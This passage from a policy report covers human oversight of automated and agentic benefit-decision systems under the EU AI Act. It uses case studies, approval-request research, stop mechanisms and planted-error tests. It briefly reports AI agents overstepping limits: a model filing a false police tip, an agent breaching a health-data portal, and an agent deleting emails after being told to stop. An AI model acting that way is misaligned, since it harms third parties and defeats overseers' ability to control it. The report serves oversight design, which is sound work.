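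The sample also has to include approvals. The EDPS recommends samples with both positive and negative outcomes, but an office worried about wrongful refusals may check only refusals. If half of the system's errors are approvals that pay too little, reviewers who check only refusals will miss all of those errors. Complaints may not reveal them either, since someone who receives 400 euros instead of 600 may not know the amount is wrong.

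A single error is informative when the office expected none of that kind. When the office already knows that about 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, it needs to estimate the rate, and small samples give imprecise estimates. For example, if reviewers find 8 errors in 500 files and detect 80 per cent of errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.9 per cent.

### Comparing groups

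Comparing error rates between groups takes far more files than finding one error. Suppose the system is wrong about 4 per cent of carers and 2 per cent of other applicants, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in the files they read. The office would need about 1,430 files from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of establishing the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 50 carers a week, that would take more than six months even if reviewers read every carer's file. If the system were wrong about 20 per cent of carers, roughly 60 files from each group would be enough.

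The provider can help because it has other customers. Article 72 requires it to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime, including data that deployers may supply. The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan, and the Commission must issue guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. If ten similar offices pooled their results, they could reach 1,430 carers' files in about three weeks. They would first need to agree on what counts as an error, since one office might count a missing explanation and another only a wrong payment.

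Reviewers can also compare similar cases directly. In its example of a family aid system, AESIA (2025) recommends giving staff information on the system's accuracy and on how consistently it treats families with similar characteristics. A reviewer could take two families with the same income and number of children, only one of which received aid, and look for the reason.

Some comparisons require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. Under Article 4a, which lawmakers added in 2026, deployers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. They also have to restrict access to the data, withhold them from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The office would therefore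 probably have to make the comparison itself and send its supplier only the results.

### When to suspend the system

Article 26(5), as the European Commission reproduces it, sets no numerical limit for when a risky system must be suspended. The office should therefore choose its thresholds before a review produces an unwelcome result.

Reviewers normally find about 8 errors in the weekly sample of 500. If the office suspends automated decisions whenever reviewers find 16 or more, chance alone should trigger a suspension less than once in two years. The faulty update, which raises the number to about 40, would almost certainly trigger one in the first week. If the error rate only doubles, reviewers will find 16 on average, so the chance of a suspension each week will be roughly even.

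Such a threshold detects only changes in the number of errors. A system that has been bad from the start can make the same high number of errors every week, so the office also needs an absolute limit on the error rate. When the harm is severe, one case may be enough to justify a suspension. For example, if the system wrongly ends someone's housing benefit because of a fault that could recur, the office should suspend that type of decision while it investigates.

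A finding may also start a reporting deadline. Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority immediately after establishing a causal link with the AI system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. They have at most 15 days, counted from when the provider (or, in some cases, the deployer) learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the office finds discriminatory refusals and waits two weeks to tell its supplier, the supplier may have only one day left to report them.

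The first report can be incomplete. The European Commission published a draft template and guidance for these reports in September 2025. After reporting, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The office should therefore ask the provider to preserve the faulty version before installing a correction. The office will also need that version to work out which applicants the fault affected.

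### Tracing people and reversing decisions

Once reviewers know the cause of an error, they should search the logs for other decisions it affected instead of waiting for complaints. If an update made the system misread one type of payslip, they need to find every decision since the update that relied on such a payslip. The search should include decisions that a caseworker approved, because she may have overlooked the same mistake. It should also include claims that applicants withdrew after the system asked them to explain income they never had.

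The office can check its search by sampling the decisions it did not select. If reviewers with a detection rate of 0.8 find no such error in 373 of these files, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the rest contain it. But the office makes 65,000 decisions in thirteen weeks, and an error in 1 per cent of them would affect 650 people, so a precise search of the logs is much more useful than a large sample afterwards.

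The office should first stop any harm that is still growing by pausing debt collection for everyone the fault may have affected, without waiting to examine each case. It should then reopen the decisions itself, since people who did not understand the original letter are unlikely to respond to a second one inviting them to appeal. Repair includes paying arrears, cancelling penalties, and correcting the information that the office has passed to other authorities or debt collectors. The office should also record what it could not repair for each person, so that it has a basis for estimating how much harm a later review can undo.

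### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in late 2013 to decide on unemployment benefits and identify fraud. State officials said it was designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). The state's auditor found that MiDAS had approved and paid benefits and then reversed the same approvals, which led to false accusations of fraud and demands for repayment. MiDAS appears to have relied mostly on programmed rules, so it might fall outside the AI Act, which covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs.

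In August 2015 Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases by itself. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency then reviewed roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. The computer had decided more than 20,000 of these cases alone, and staff had played some part in about 28,000.

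The Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93 per cent in the cases the computer had decided. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, later put the rate at 44 per cent where staff had been involved. The staff's involvement may not explain the lower rate, because the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. Many false accusations remained even where staff had been involved.

The computer's error rate was 93 per cent, so checking a small sample could have exposed the problem in a single afternoon in late 2013. A reviewer who caught 80 per cent of errors and drew three of the computer's cases at random would have had a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

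The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency completed its review in August 2017 and was refunding more than 20.8 million dollars (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay another 20 million dollars to settle a class action. By then, some people had lived with an accusation of fraud for years, and a refund does not undo the selling and borrowing they had to do in the meantime.

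### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic and no AI. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and was unemployed in the second appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those for which they had correctly reported no income.

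Officers had previously investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for information. Under Robodebt, the government largely left it to recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way was not consistent with the law.

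The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million of this from about 381,000 people. It refunded the money and paid 112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

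Because the calculation was wrong, the office responsible could have identified everyone affected by searching for debts based on averaged income. This made refunds comparatively simple once the government decided to pay them. They were delayed because the government spent years defending the method.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score benefit applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. Until 2018, the model considered whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they did not know what to look for.

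The model was only part of the cause. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, described how officials applied the law so strictly that parents could have to repay a whole year's childcare benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. A review that measured only the accuracy of the risk scores would have missed most of this harm.

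By 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least 30,000 euros and relief from many of their debts. Repair took years, partly because officials had to reconstruct what had happened to each family, and parents who asked for their files had received largely blacked-out pages. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,100 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed outside their homes between 2015 and 2020. The count does not establish that the benefit debts caused these placements, but where they did, compensation cannot restore the time families lost.

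### Warnings that change nothing

In both Australia and the Netherlands, people found the problem well before the government stopped it. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal rejected debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal against these decisions, but it kept using the method for more than two years. In March 2017, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority advised in an internal memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation in the same case that August, but the parents had to wait for it until after another inquiry in 2019.

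The EDPS recommends reporting oversight results to management regularly. These cases suggest that a report is not enough if managers can file it without acting on it. Each finding in the benefits office should have a deadline and a named person responsible for it. If that person has not decided what to do by the deadline, the office should automatically suspend the type of decision concerned. Someone outside the unit that runs the system should be able to see which findings are still open.

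Appeals are also an unreliable measure of error. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) derives an error rate of 92 per cent because only 8 per cent of appeals confirmed fraud. The state's own review found a similar rate, 93 per cent, but people who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal, so the two figures could easily have been far apart. According to the same report, in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, which kept them from appealing in time, so an office that counted only appeals would have assumed that these people accepted the findings.

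In the Netherlands, by contrast, appeals understated the harm. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rule until October 2019, so parents kept losing and the tax authority could treat its record in court as proof that it was right. The benefits office should use successful appeals to decide which kinds of cases to sample, and estimate its error rate from separate random samples. Its reviewers should also check some of the appeals that applicants lost.

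## Overseeing AI agents that act faster than people can check

A weekly review may be frequent enough for a system that makes one decision per claim, but an AI agent can do far more damage between reviews because it carries out a task as a chain of actions. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect that environment. Suppose the benefits office starts using an agent that, for each claim, reads the attachments, queries the tax register, writes to an employer, updates the file, sends a letter and schedules a payment. If this takes 20 actions per claim, the office's 1,000 daily decisions would involve 20,000 actions.

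Suppose an agent handles 1,000 claims, each requiring 20 actions. At two actions a second, it finishes in less than three hours. If caseworkers had to approve every action in the ten reviewer-hours the office can spare, they would have 1.8 seconds for each. If 2 per cent of claims go wrong, each because of one wrong action, a caseworker who approves whole decisions sees an error in one file out of 50, while one who approves single actions sees an error in one action out of 1,000. Reviewers are more likely to miss an error when errors are rarer.

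Some errors become visible only when several actions are viewed together. Suppose an AI agent can't open an attached payslip and records it as missing. It sends a reminder to the applicant's old address, waits 14 days and asks to close the claim because nobody replied. Each step follows the office's rules. A caseworker who sees only the final request has good reason to approve it. To catch the error, she needs to see all the steps, including the failure to open the attachment.

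An agent's actions can also have effects outside the office. The office can restore its own database from a backup, but if the agent writes to an employer about someone's income, the office cannot undo the disclosure that this person has applied for benefits. Another authority's agent might read that the claim is closed and stop a rent subsidy. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, warns that mistakes can spread from one agent to others. The brief also cites a stock market crash in which trading algorithms briefly wiped out nearly 1 trillion dollars, although no individual system had malfunctioned.

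### When an agent falls under Article 14

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are sufficient to cover them, though it calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". Article 14 therefore applies to an agent if its intended purpose makes it a high-risk system. It normally covers an agent that evaluates whether people qualify for essential benefits, but not one that helps programmers write ordinary software.

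An office might divide the work between several agents, so that one reads payslips, another calculates income and a third drafts the refusal. The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat these agents as one high-risk system, but a procedural function can fall outside that system if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case. An agent that books appointments could meet this test. It would probably fail the test if it also recorded missed appointments and the eligibility agent counted these against applicants.

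### How people respond to permission requests

Most of the evidence on approving an agent's actions comes from programming. Coding agents edit files and run commands, and often ask for permission first. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this does not prove carelessness. When the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject 39 per cent of the time. Some of these rejections may be a matter of taste, but users evidently engage more with plans than with individual requests.

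Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous requests. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A caseworker reviewing 20 actions per claim would reach her fiftieth request during the third claim of the day.

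An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so having them review what the check allowed would have added very little. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But a caseworker approving an agent's routine steps could easily fall into the same habit.

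People did much better in an independent experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions and took about eight seconds per action.

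Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant might have wanted the lounge pass. The task was easier than the one Anthropic set, because the requests described each action in plain language and more than a third of them were overreach. Participants also blocked about 6 per cent of the actions the task required. At these rates, the benefits office's caseworkers would each day stop 12 of the 20 wrong actions but hold up almost 1,200 correct ones.

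The wording of an approval request may matter a great deal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not told them enough; some cases involved both. Requests typically showed the command but not its effect on the files. A caseworker in a benefits office can more easily spot a problem in "change the bank account for 340 claimants" than in "run the address update". She also has to judge whether the action belongs to the task at all, a difficulty that *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes for programmers.

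People approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience with an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The agent asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may reflect people learning to change the settings. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

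These users seem to be moving from approving actions before they take effect to monitoring agents as they work. That may be sensible, but the interruption rate cannot show whether it is, because it reflects only the problems people noticed.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was most common for connecting to the internet or other outside services, where mistakes can be hardest to undo. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely as the others to approve actions this way.

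Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The survey cannot establish why, and its sample was not representative. But it supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubt about Article 14(4)(b), that making overseers aware of a bias may not change what they do.

The freedom developers gave their agents depended far more on the developer than on the type of work. In a benefits office, the same pattern would make an applicant's protection depend on which caseworker was supervising the agent that day. Managers should therefore decide which actions need approval, instead of letting each caseworker choose in their own settings.

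### How late discovery can be

Only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did. Without such records, an organisation may learn of a harmful action only if an outsider complains.

Two incidents in 2026, neither of them a case under Article 14, show how long discovery or notification can take. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune (2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reported that detecting and reporting this took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable". In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age (2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government was unaware of the breach until the agent came to its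 attention in September.

The direct harm appears to have been small in both cases. The police site had marked the tip as spam, and the Australian prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor, though he found the incident "completely unacceptable". The delays would matter more in decisions about benefits, where someone wrongly refused them in June could have lost their home by September.

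Both actions affected systems belonging to someone else. An organisation that receives one odd message has little reason to suspect an AI agent, so the agent's operator usually has a better chance of discovering what happened. The benefits office should therefore log every message its agent sends outside the office, and review these messages separately and more often than changes to its own files. It should also agree in advance whom to inform. The Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of one, so they put little pressure on an organisation to look for incidents.

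The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. According to Uuk, it wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices.

### Which actions should wait for a person

The office can require approval only for actions that are irreversible or affect people outside it, but even these may be too many. If two of the 20 actions per claim meet the test, caseworkers get 2,000 requests a day and have 18 seconds for each. The office has to narrow the selection to about 100 actions a day, which leaves six minutes for each, and use other controls for the rest.

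Delayed execution is one way to oversee agents that act faster than people can check. For example, an agent can prepare letters during the day, and the office's software sends them the next morning unless someone intervenes. This veto window also lets a supervisor look at the whole batch. She might notice 300 reminders about missing payslips, none of which would look odd alone. Delay does not work for a query whose answer the agent needs before it can continue.

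The table applies these options to typical actions, assuming that the law permits the office to automate the decisions concerned.

| Agent's action | Can the office undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | No, if it reads something it should not | Access only to the claim it is working on |
| Updating a claim file | Yes, if the log keeps the old entry | Immediate execution, review by sample |
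| Sending a reminder to an applicant | Partly | Delay until the next morning |
| Writing to an employer | No | Approval, with the full text on screen |
| Changing bank details | Partly, if quickly | Approval, with the applicant's request on screen |
| Refusing a new claim | Partly, if quickly | Hourly cap, approval for the riskiest cases |
| Ending a housing benefit | Often not | Approval in every case |

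### Limits set in advance

Software outside the agent should enforce these limits. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. An instruction works only if the agent follows it. If the agent's account lacks permission to end a housing benefit, how the agent interprets its instructions matters much less.

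People who set limits for an agent also have to decide in advance whether it may act. In Yan's experiment, another 35 participants each set four rules, one each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that was asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as requests, and they approved two thirds of those requests. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreach actions they covered.

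Yan recruited some participants later and assigned them to the rule-setting group, so the groups are not fully comparable. The comparison still suggests that a long list of "ask" rules is a poor substitute for deciding what the agent may do.

Lawyers and designers can disagree about whether such limits count as human oversight. Article 14(3) and Recital 73 give some support to the view that they do, since both accept measures built into the system. Baum and Laux add the practical argument that people can still control the range of actions open to an agent even when it acts too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to correct its individual actions.

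On the other hand, deciding how much an agent may do looks like ordinary product design. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an agent's autonomy as something developers can choose deliberately, separately from its capability. Article 9 already requires providers to reduce risks through design. If fixed limits were also enough to satisfy Article 14, that article would add little, and nobody would need to oversee the system while it was in use, even though Article 14(1) requires this. A limit also cannot detect a wrong refusal that falls within it.

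Baum and Laux treat limits that nobody can revise as ordinary design, as in their example of the braking car. To count as human oversight, limits must also apply to a live process and fit the particular place where the system is used, and the person responsible must be prepared and able to intervene effectively.

This also seems a reasonable way to read the Act, although no court has yet settled the question. If the supplier set a cap on refusals years ago and nobody has looked at it since, the cap is part of the agent's design rather than human oversight. It becomes part of oversight if a supervisor gets an alert whenever the agent reaches the cap, can find out why and can lower it the same day. The office would still need her, or someone else, to be able to disregard, reverse and stop what the agent does within its limits.

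### Pauses and the stop function

An automatic pause gives a person time to look without relying on her to notice the problem first. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval if the software blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The benefits agent could pause when several attachments fail to open, or when its refusals rise well above their usual level. A caseworker would then receive a specific question, which she is more likely to think about than her fiftieth routine request. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to check when its instructions were ambiguous.

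If an agent does not pause, someone has to stop it, which takes time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In 35 seconds, an agent taking two actions a second can complete 70 actions.

OpenAI's Control Room system checks whether a job still has permission to run each time the job asks the model for more output, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions, a halt order can take up to 35 seconds to reach every check. OpenAI aims to make stopping immediate.

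The time before the halt order usually matters more. The number of actions an agent can take before it stops is

v · (n + h + s)

where v is its speed, n the time until someone notices the problem, h the time until they order a halt, and s the time the halt takes. If a supervisor notices after ten minutes and needs another two to decide, an agent taking two actions a second completes 1,510 actions, only 70 of them after the order. The office would gain more from an earlier alert than from a faster button. A limit helps here too, because a cap of 50 refusals in any 60 minutes holds however long the supervisor takes.

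OpenAI's system covers its research work, and the company has separate arrangements for the services it sells. A benefits office should therefore ask its own supplier how long a halt takes. That time should run until the agent's actions stop affecting claimants, because blocking a model's output does not recall a payment order that has already reached the bank. The office can also withdraw the agent's access to the bank and the mail system without waiting for the supplier.

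Article 14(4)(e) requires a procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", because an abrupt stop can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 housing benefits at the end of the month. For each one, it reserves the money, instructs the bank, records the payment and files a confirmation. After 600 payments, a supervisor presses stop. If the agent has just instructed the bank to make the next payment but has not yet recorded it, that tenant has her money but the office's records show that she is still waiting, and an agent that resumes from those records will pay her twice. The other 399 tenants have no rent money, although there may be nothing wrong with their claims.

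A safe halt would let the agent finish the payment it has begun and stop it from starting another. Each payment should carry a unique reference so that the bank can reject duplicates. Staff would then compare the office's records with the bank's and pay the remaining tenants through an ordinary payment program or by hand.

If the agent is sending money to the wrong accounts, it should not finish the current payment. The office therefore also needs an immediate stop that cuts the agent's access to the bank and leaves staff to sort out the unfinished payment. The office must also choose whether payments stop or continue when the stop system itself breaks down. OpenAI's stop system blocks all model output if it fails. That is sensible for research, but a benefits office that did the same would need another way to pay rent money due that day.

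## Testing and documenting that oversight works

The benefits office can rehearse its stop procedure and see whether tenants still get their rent money. It is harder to find out whether caseworkers catch the system's errors, because nobody knows in advance which of the day's 1,000 decisions are wrong.

### Checklists and tests with real overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether the system has a stop button and whether overseers have had adequate training. Or the auditor can have real overseers work with the system for a set time and measure how often they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

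A checklist takes few resources to apply, but an ineffective arrangement can pass it. The Polish employment advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm, so an auditor would have marked that item as met even though managers discouraged the advisers from using it. Langer and colleagues add that no checklist can be complete, because someone can always add a more specific item, such as a maximum length for an oversight shift. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could describe whatever it had set up as the best possible option.

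Tests with real overseers provide direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they require people who know how to design and interpret them. Results from one office may not apply to another, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for example by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Cigna's doctors were qualified and had the authority to refuse a denial, yet they signed denials in batches. It would be better to use the checklist for things that either exist or don't, such as a stop button, and to test whether overseers detect problems whatever the checklist shows.

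### A test with 60 planted errors

Suppose the office takes 1,000 closed claims that its weekly reviews have found to be correct. It plants an error in 60 of them, each of a kind the system has made before. Ten caseworkers then check 100 files each in a copy of the system. At six minutes per file, this takes 100 hours, as much time as the gate on the riskiest files takes in two working weeks.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
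|---|---|---|---|
| Files with a planted error | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Correct files | 47 | 893 | 940 |
| All files | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 42 out of 60, or 70 per cent, and the false-rejection rate is 47 out of 940, or 5 per cent. Someone should reread the 47 files before the office counts the rejections as mistakes, because the weekly reviews may have missed a real error in some of them.

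With only 60 planted errors, the detection rate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 57 to 80 per cent. The office would need roughly 240 planted errors to halve that width. Each caseworker sees only about six planted errors, and the interval for someone who catches four of them runs from about 30 to 90 per cent, so the office should not use these results to rank its staff.

It could cut the test to 20 hours by hiding the 60 errors among 200 files instead of 1,000, but 30% of the files would then be wrong. People miss fewer errors when errors are common, so such a test would probably overstate the share of errors the caseworkers catch in their daily work.

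### Why the rejection rate proves little

The caseworkers rejected 8.9 per cent of all files, but that rate alone does not show that they checked carefully. A team that rejected 89 files at random would have the same rate and would catch only about five of the 60 errors (60 · 0.089 = 5.3).

The EDPS checklist gives the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as examples of performance indicators for oversight. An office can get the frequency of overrides from its logs, but it can measure the error detection rate only if it knows which outputs are wrong. It may therefore be tempted to report only the frequency of overrides.

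Once the office knows both the detection rate and the false-rejection rate, it can calculate the caseworkers' sensitivity, the measure from signal detection theory that separates their ability to spot errors from their readiness to object. It is usually written d′, and for the test it is

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.05) = 0.52 + 1.64 ≈ 2.2

The measure d′ assumes that every file gives the caseworker a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. Wrong files give a stronger impression on average, but some correct files give a stronger impression than some wrong ones. The value of d′ is the difference between the two averages, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a team that rejects at random. The test had so few planted errors that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.8 and 2.5. The calculation also assumes that impressions vary equally in both groups, which may not be exactly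 true.

Sensitivity helps the office judge the effect of a change. Suppose a new screen raises the detection rate from 70 to 81 per cent and the false-rejection rate from 5 to 10 per cent. Sensitivity is still about 2.2, so the caseworkers object more readily but have not become better at recognising errors. The table shows how different degrees of readiness to object would affect 1,000 real decisions, 20 of them wrong, if sensitivity stayed the same.

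| False-rejection rate | Detection rate | Errors caught | Correct decisions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 9 | 10 |
| 5% | 70% | 14 | 49 |
| 10% | 81% | 16 | 98 |
| 20% | 91% | 18 | 196 |

Caseworkers who detect 70 per cent of wrong decisions would reject 49 correct decisions to catch 14 wrong ones if they reviewed every decision. If they reviewed only the riskiest 100 files, ten of which contain an error, they would catch seven errors and wrongly reject four or five files. The same reviewers may therefore be good enough for an approval gate that covers only the riskiest files, but not for one that covers every decision.

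The number of wrong decisions depends partly on what happens after a caseworker rejects an output. In the test, 60 outputs were wrong before review. The caseworkers missed 18 of these and rejected 47 correct outputs, so if every rejection led to the opposite decision, 65 decisions would be wrong. If a colleague rechecked the rejected files and restored 40 of the 47 correct outputs, without dismissing any valid objections, only 25 would be wrong. The office should therefore test the whole procedure, including the recheck.

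### Finding out why reviewers missed an error

An average of 70 per cent can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the office planted three kinds of error, 20 of each:

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| The system misread a payslip | 19 of 20 |
| The system applied last year's income limit | 16 of 20 |
| The system overlooked a disabled child in the household | 7 of 20 |

The remedy depends on why caseworkers missed the child in 13 files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* can help the office find the reason with a framework that researchers from several disciplines developed after a 2025 seminar. Under this framework, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available to overseers, that they notice it, and that they interpret it correctly. For an intervention to succeed, they must also be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible in the situation.

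If the child's medical certificate was not on the screen, the supplier has to change the screen. If it was there but the caseworker never opened it, she may need more time or a prompt to check who lives in the household. If she opened it and did not realise the family was entitled to more money, she needs training. If she recorded a provisional objection and then approved the output anyway, the office should find out whether she was afraid to object.

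*Keeping an Eye on AI* also divides oversight into at least three layers. In the first, people correct single outputs in real time. In the second, people look for faults across many outputs and redesign or retrain the system. In the third, compliance staff enforce legal and contractual obligations. Planted errors in individual files test only the first layer. To test whether anyone notices patterns, the office could show its supervisor a replayed week in which refusals of one group slowly rise, and record how many days pass before she asks why. To test compliance oversight, it could pick ten old findings and check whether the person responsible acted on them by the deadline.

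Real-time oversight includes taking over when the system fails. The office can test this by halting the system on a quiet morning, timing how long staff need to reach a safe state, and counting how many claims they can then decide by hand.

Such tests do not suit oversight problems where people disagree about the right answer. Caseworkers can confidently reject a misread payslip, but Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, which a system cannot satisfy all at once. Before testing whether reviewers notice unfair treatment, the office has to write down what counts as unfair, and the result will be only as convincing as that definition.

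### Keeping planted errors away from real applicants

Caseworkers who know they are taking a test may check more carefully than usual, and no real applicant loses money if they make a mistake. Research on oversight has a similar weakness. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

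The office can get more realistic results by placing seeded test cases in the live queue, but official advice differs on whether it should. AESIA recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes, but only for test environments, because using it in a live system could cause a real error. The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies regularly, as long as this does not affect individuals or impair the operators' performance.

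AESIA's caution makes sense for a mode that corrupts the system's own outputs, because a real applicant's claim could pass through it. A separate, invented claim carries less risk. The office could run the full test in a copy of the system before launch, then add three invented claims with planted errors each day to the 100 files reviewed before decisions take effect. These would take 18 minutes a day to review and would raise the share of wrong files only from 10 to about 13 per cent. After 20 working days, the office would have another 60 results.

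Several precautions keep these cases away from applicants:

- The office invents the applicants, or alters copies of closed files so thoroughly that nobody can recognise the person. It never plants an error in a real claim.
- Each case carries a marker that caseworkers cannot see. Separate software blocks every letter, payment and query to another authority for a marked case, whatever the caseworker decides.
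- The telephone numbers in the file lead to the person who runs the test. Otherwise a diligent caseworker might call a real employer about someone who does not exist.
- Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the cases and checks every evening that nothing about them has left the office.
- Staff remove the cases from the office's statistics and from any data the supplier uses to retrain the system.
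- The office suspends the seeding when a backlog builds up, so that real applicants do not wait longer because of a test.

Caseworkers should know that seeded cases exist, though not when they will appear. After each decision on a seeded case, the screen can show that the file was a test and what the error was. This feedback may also improve detection, as in the experiments by Becker and colleagues. The office's rule on blame should cover seeded cases too, because caseworkers who fear the test may start rejecting everything that looks slightly odd.

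### The draft European standard

The Act sets no minimum detection rate. Providers might look for one in the harmonised standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, but it is still a draft. CEN says the standard is mainly for organisations, in any sector, that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In December 2025, AESIA still listed human oversight under a combined draft with logging and transparency, but human oversight now has its own document.

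DIN, the German standards body, published the draft for comment on 7 August 2026. The full text costs at least 105.20 euros, but the table of contents is public. Its headings, some of them shortened here, give the subjects the standard covers but not its requirements. An office can still use them to find gaps in its own plans.

| Subject in CEN's draft | A question for the benefits office |
|---|---|
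| Reaction timeframe | How quickly must someone act before a wrong refusal costs a tenant their home? |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Which of the agent's actions are too fast for anyone to stop? |
| Overload and conflict | How many files can a caseworker check before she starts missing errors? |
| Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring | Which of these does each type of decision need? |
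| Awareness of automation bias, and testing for it | What share of planted errors do caseworkers catch? |
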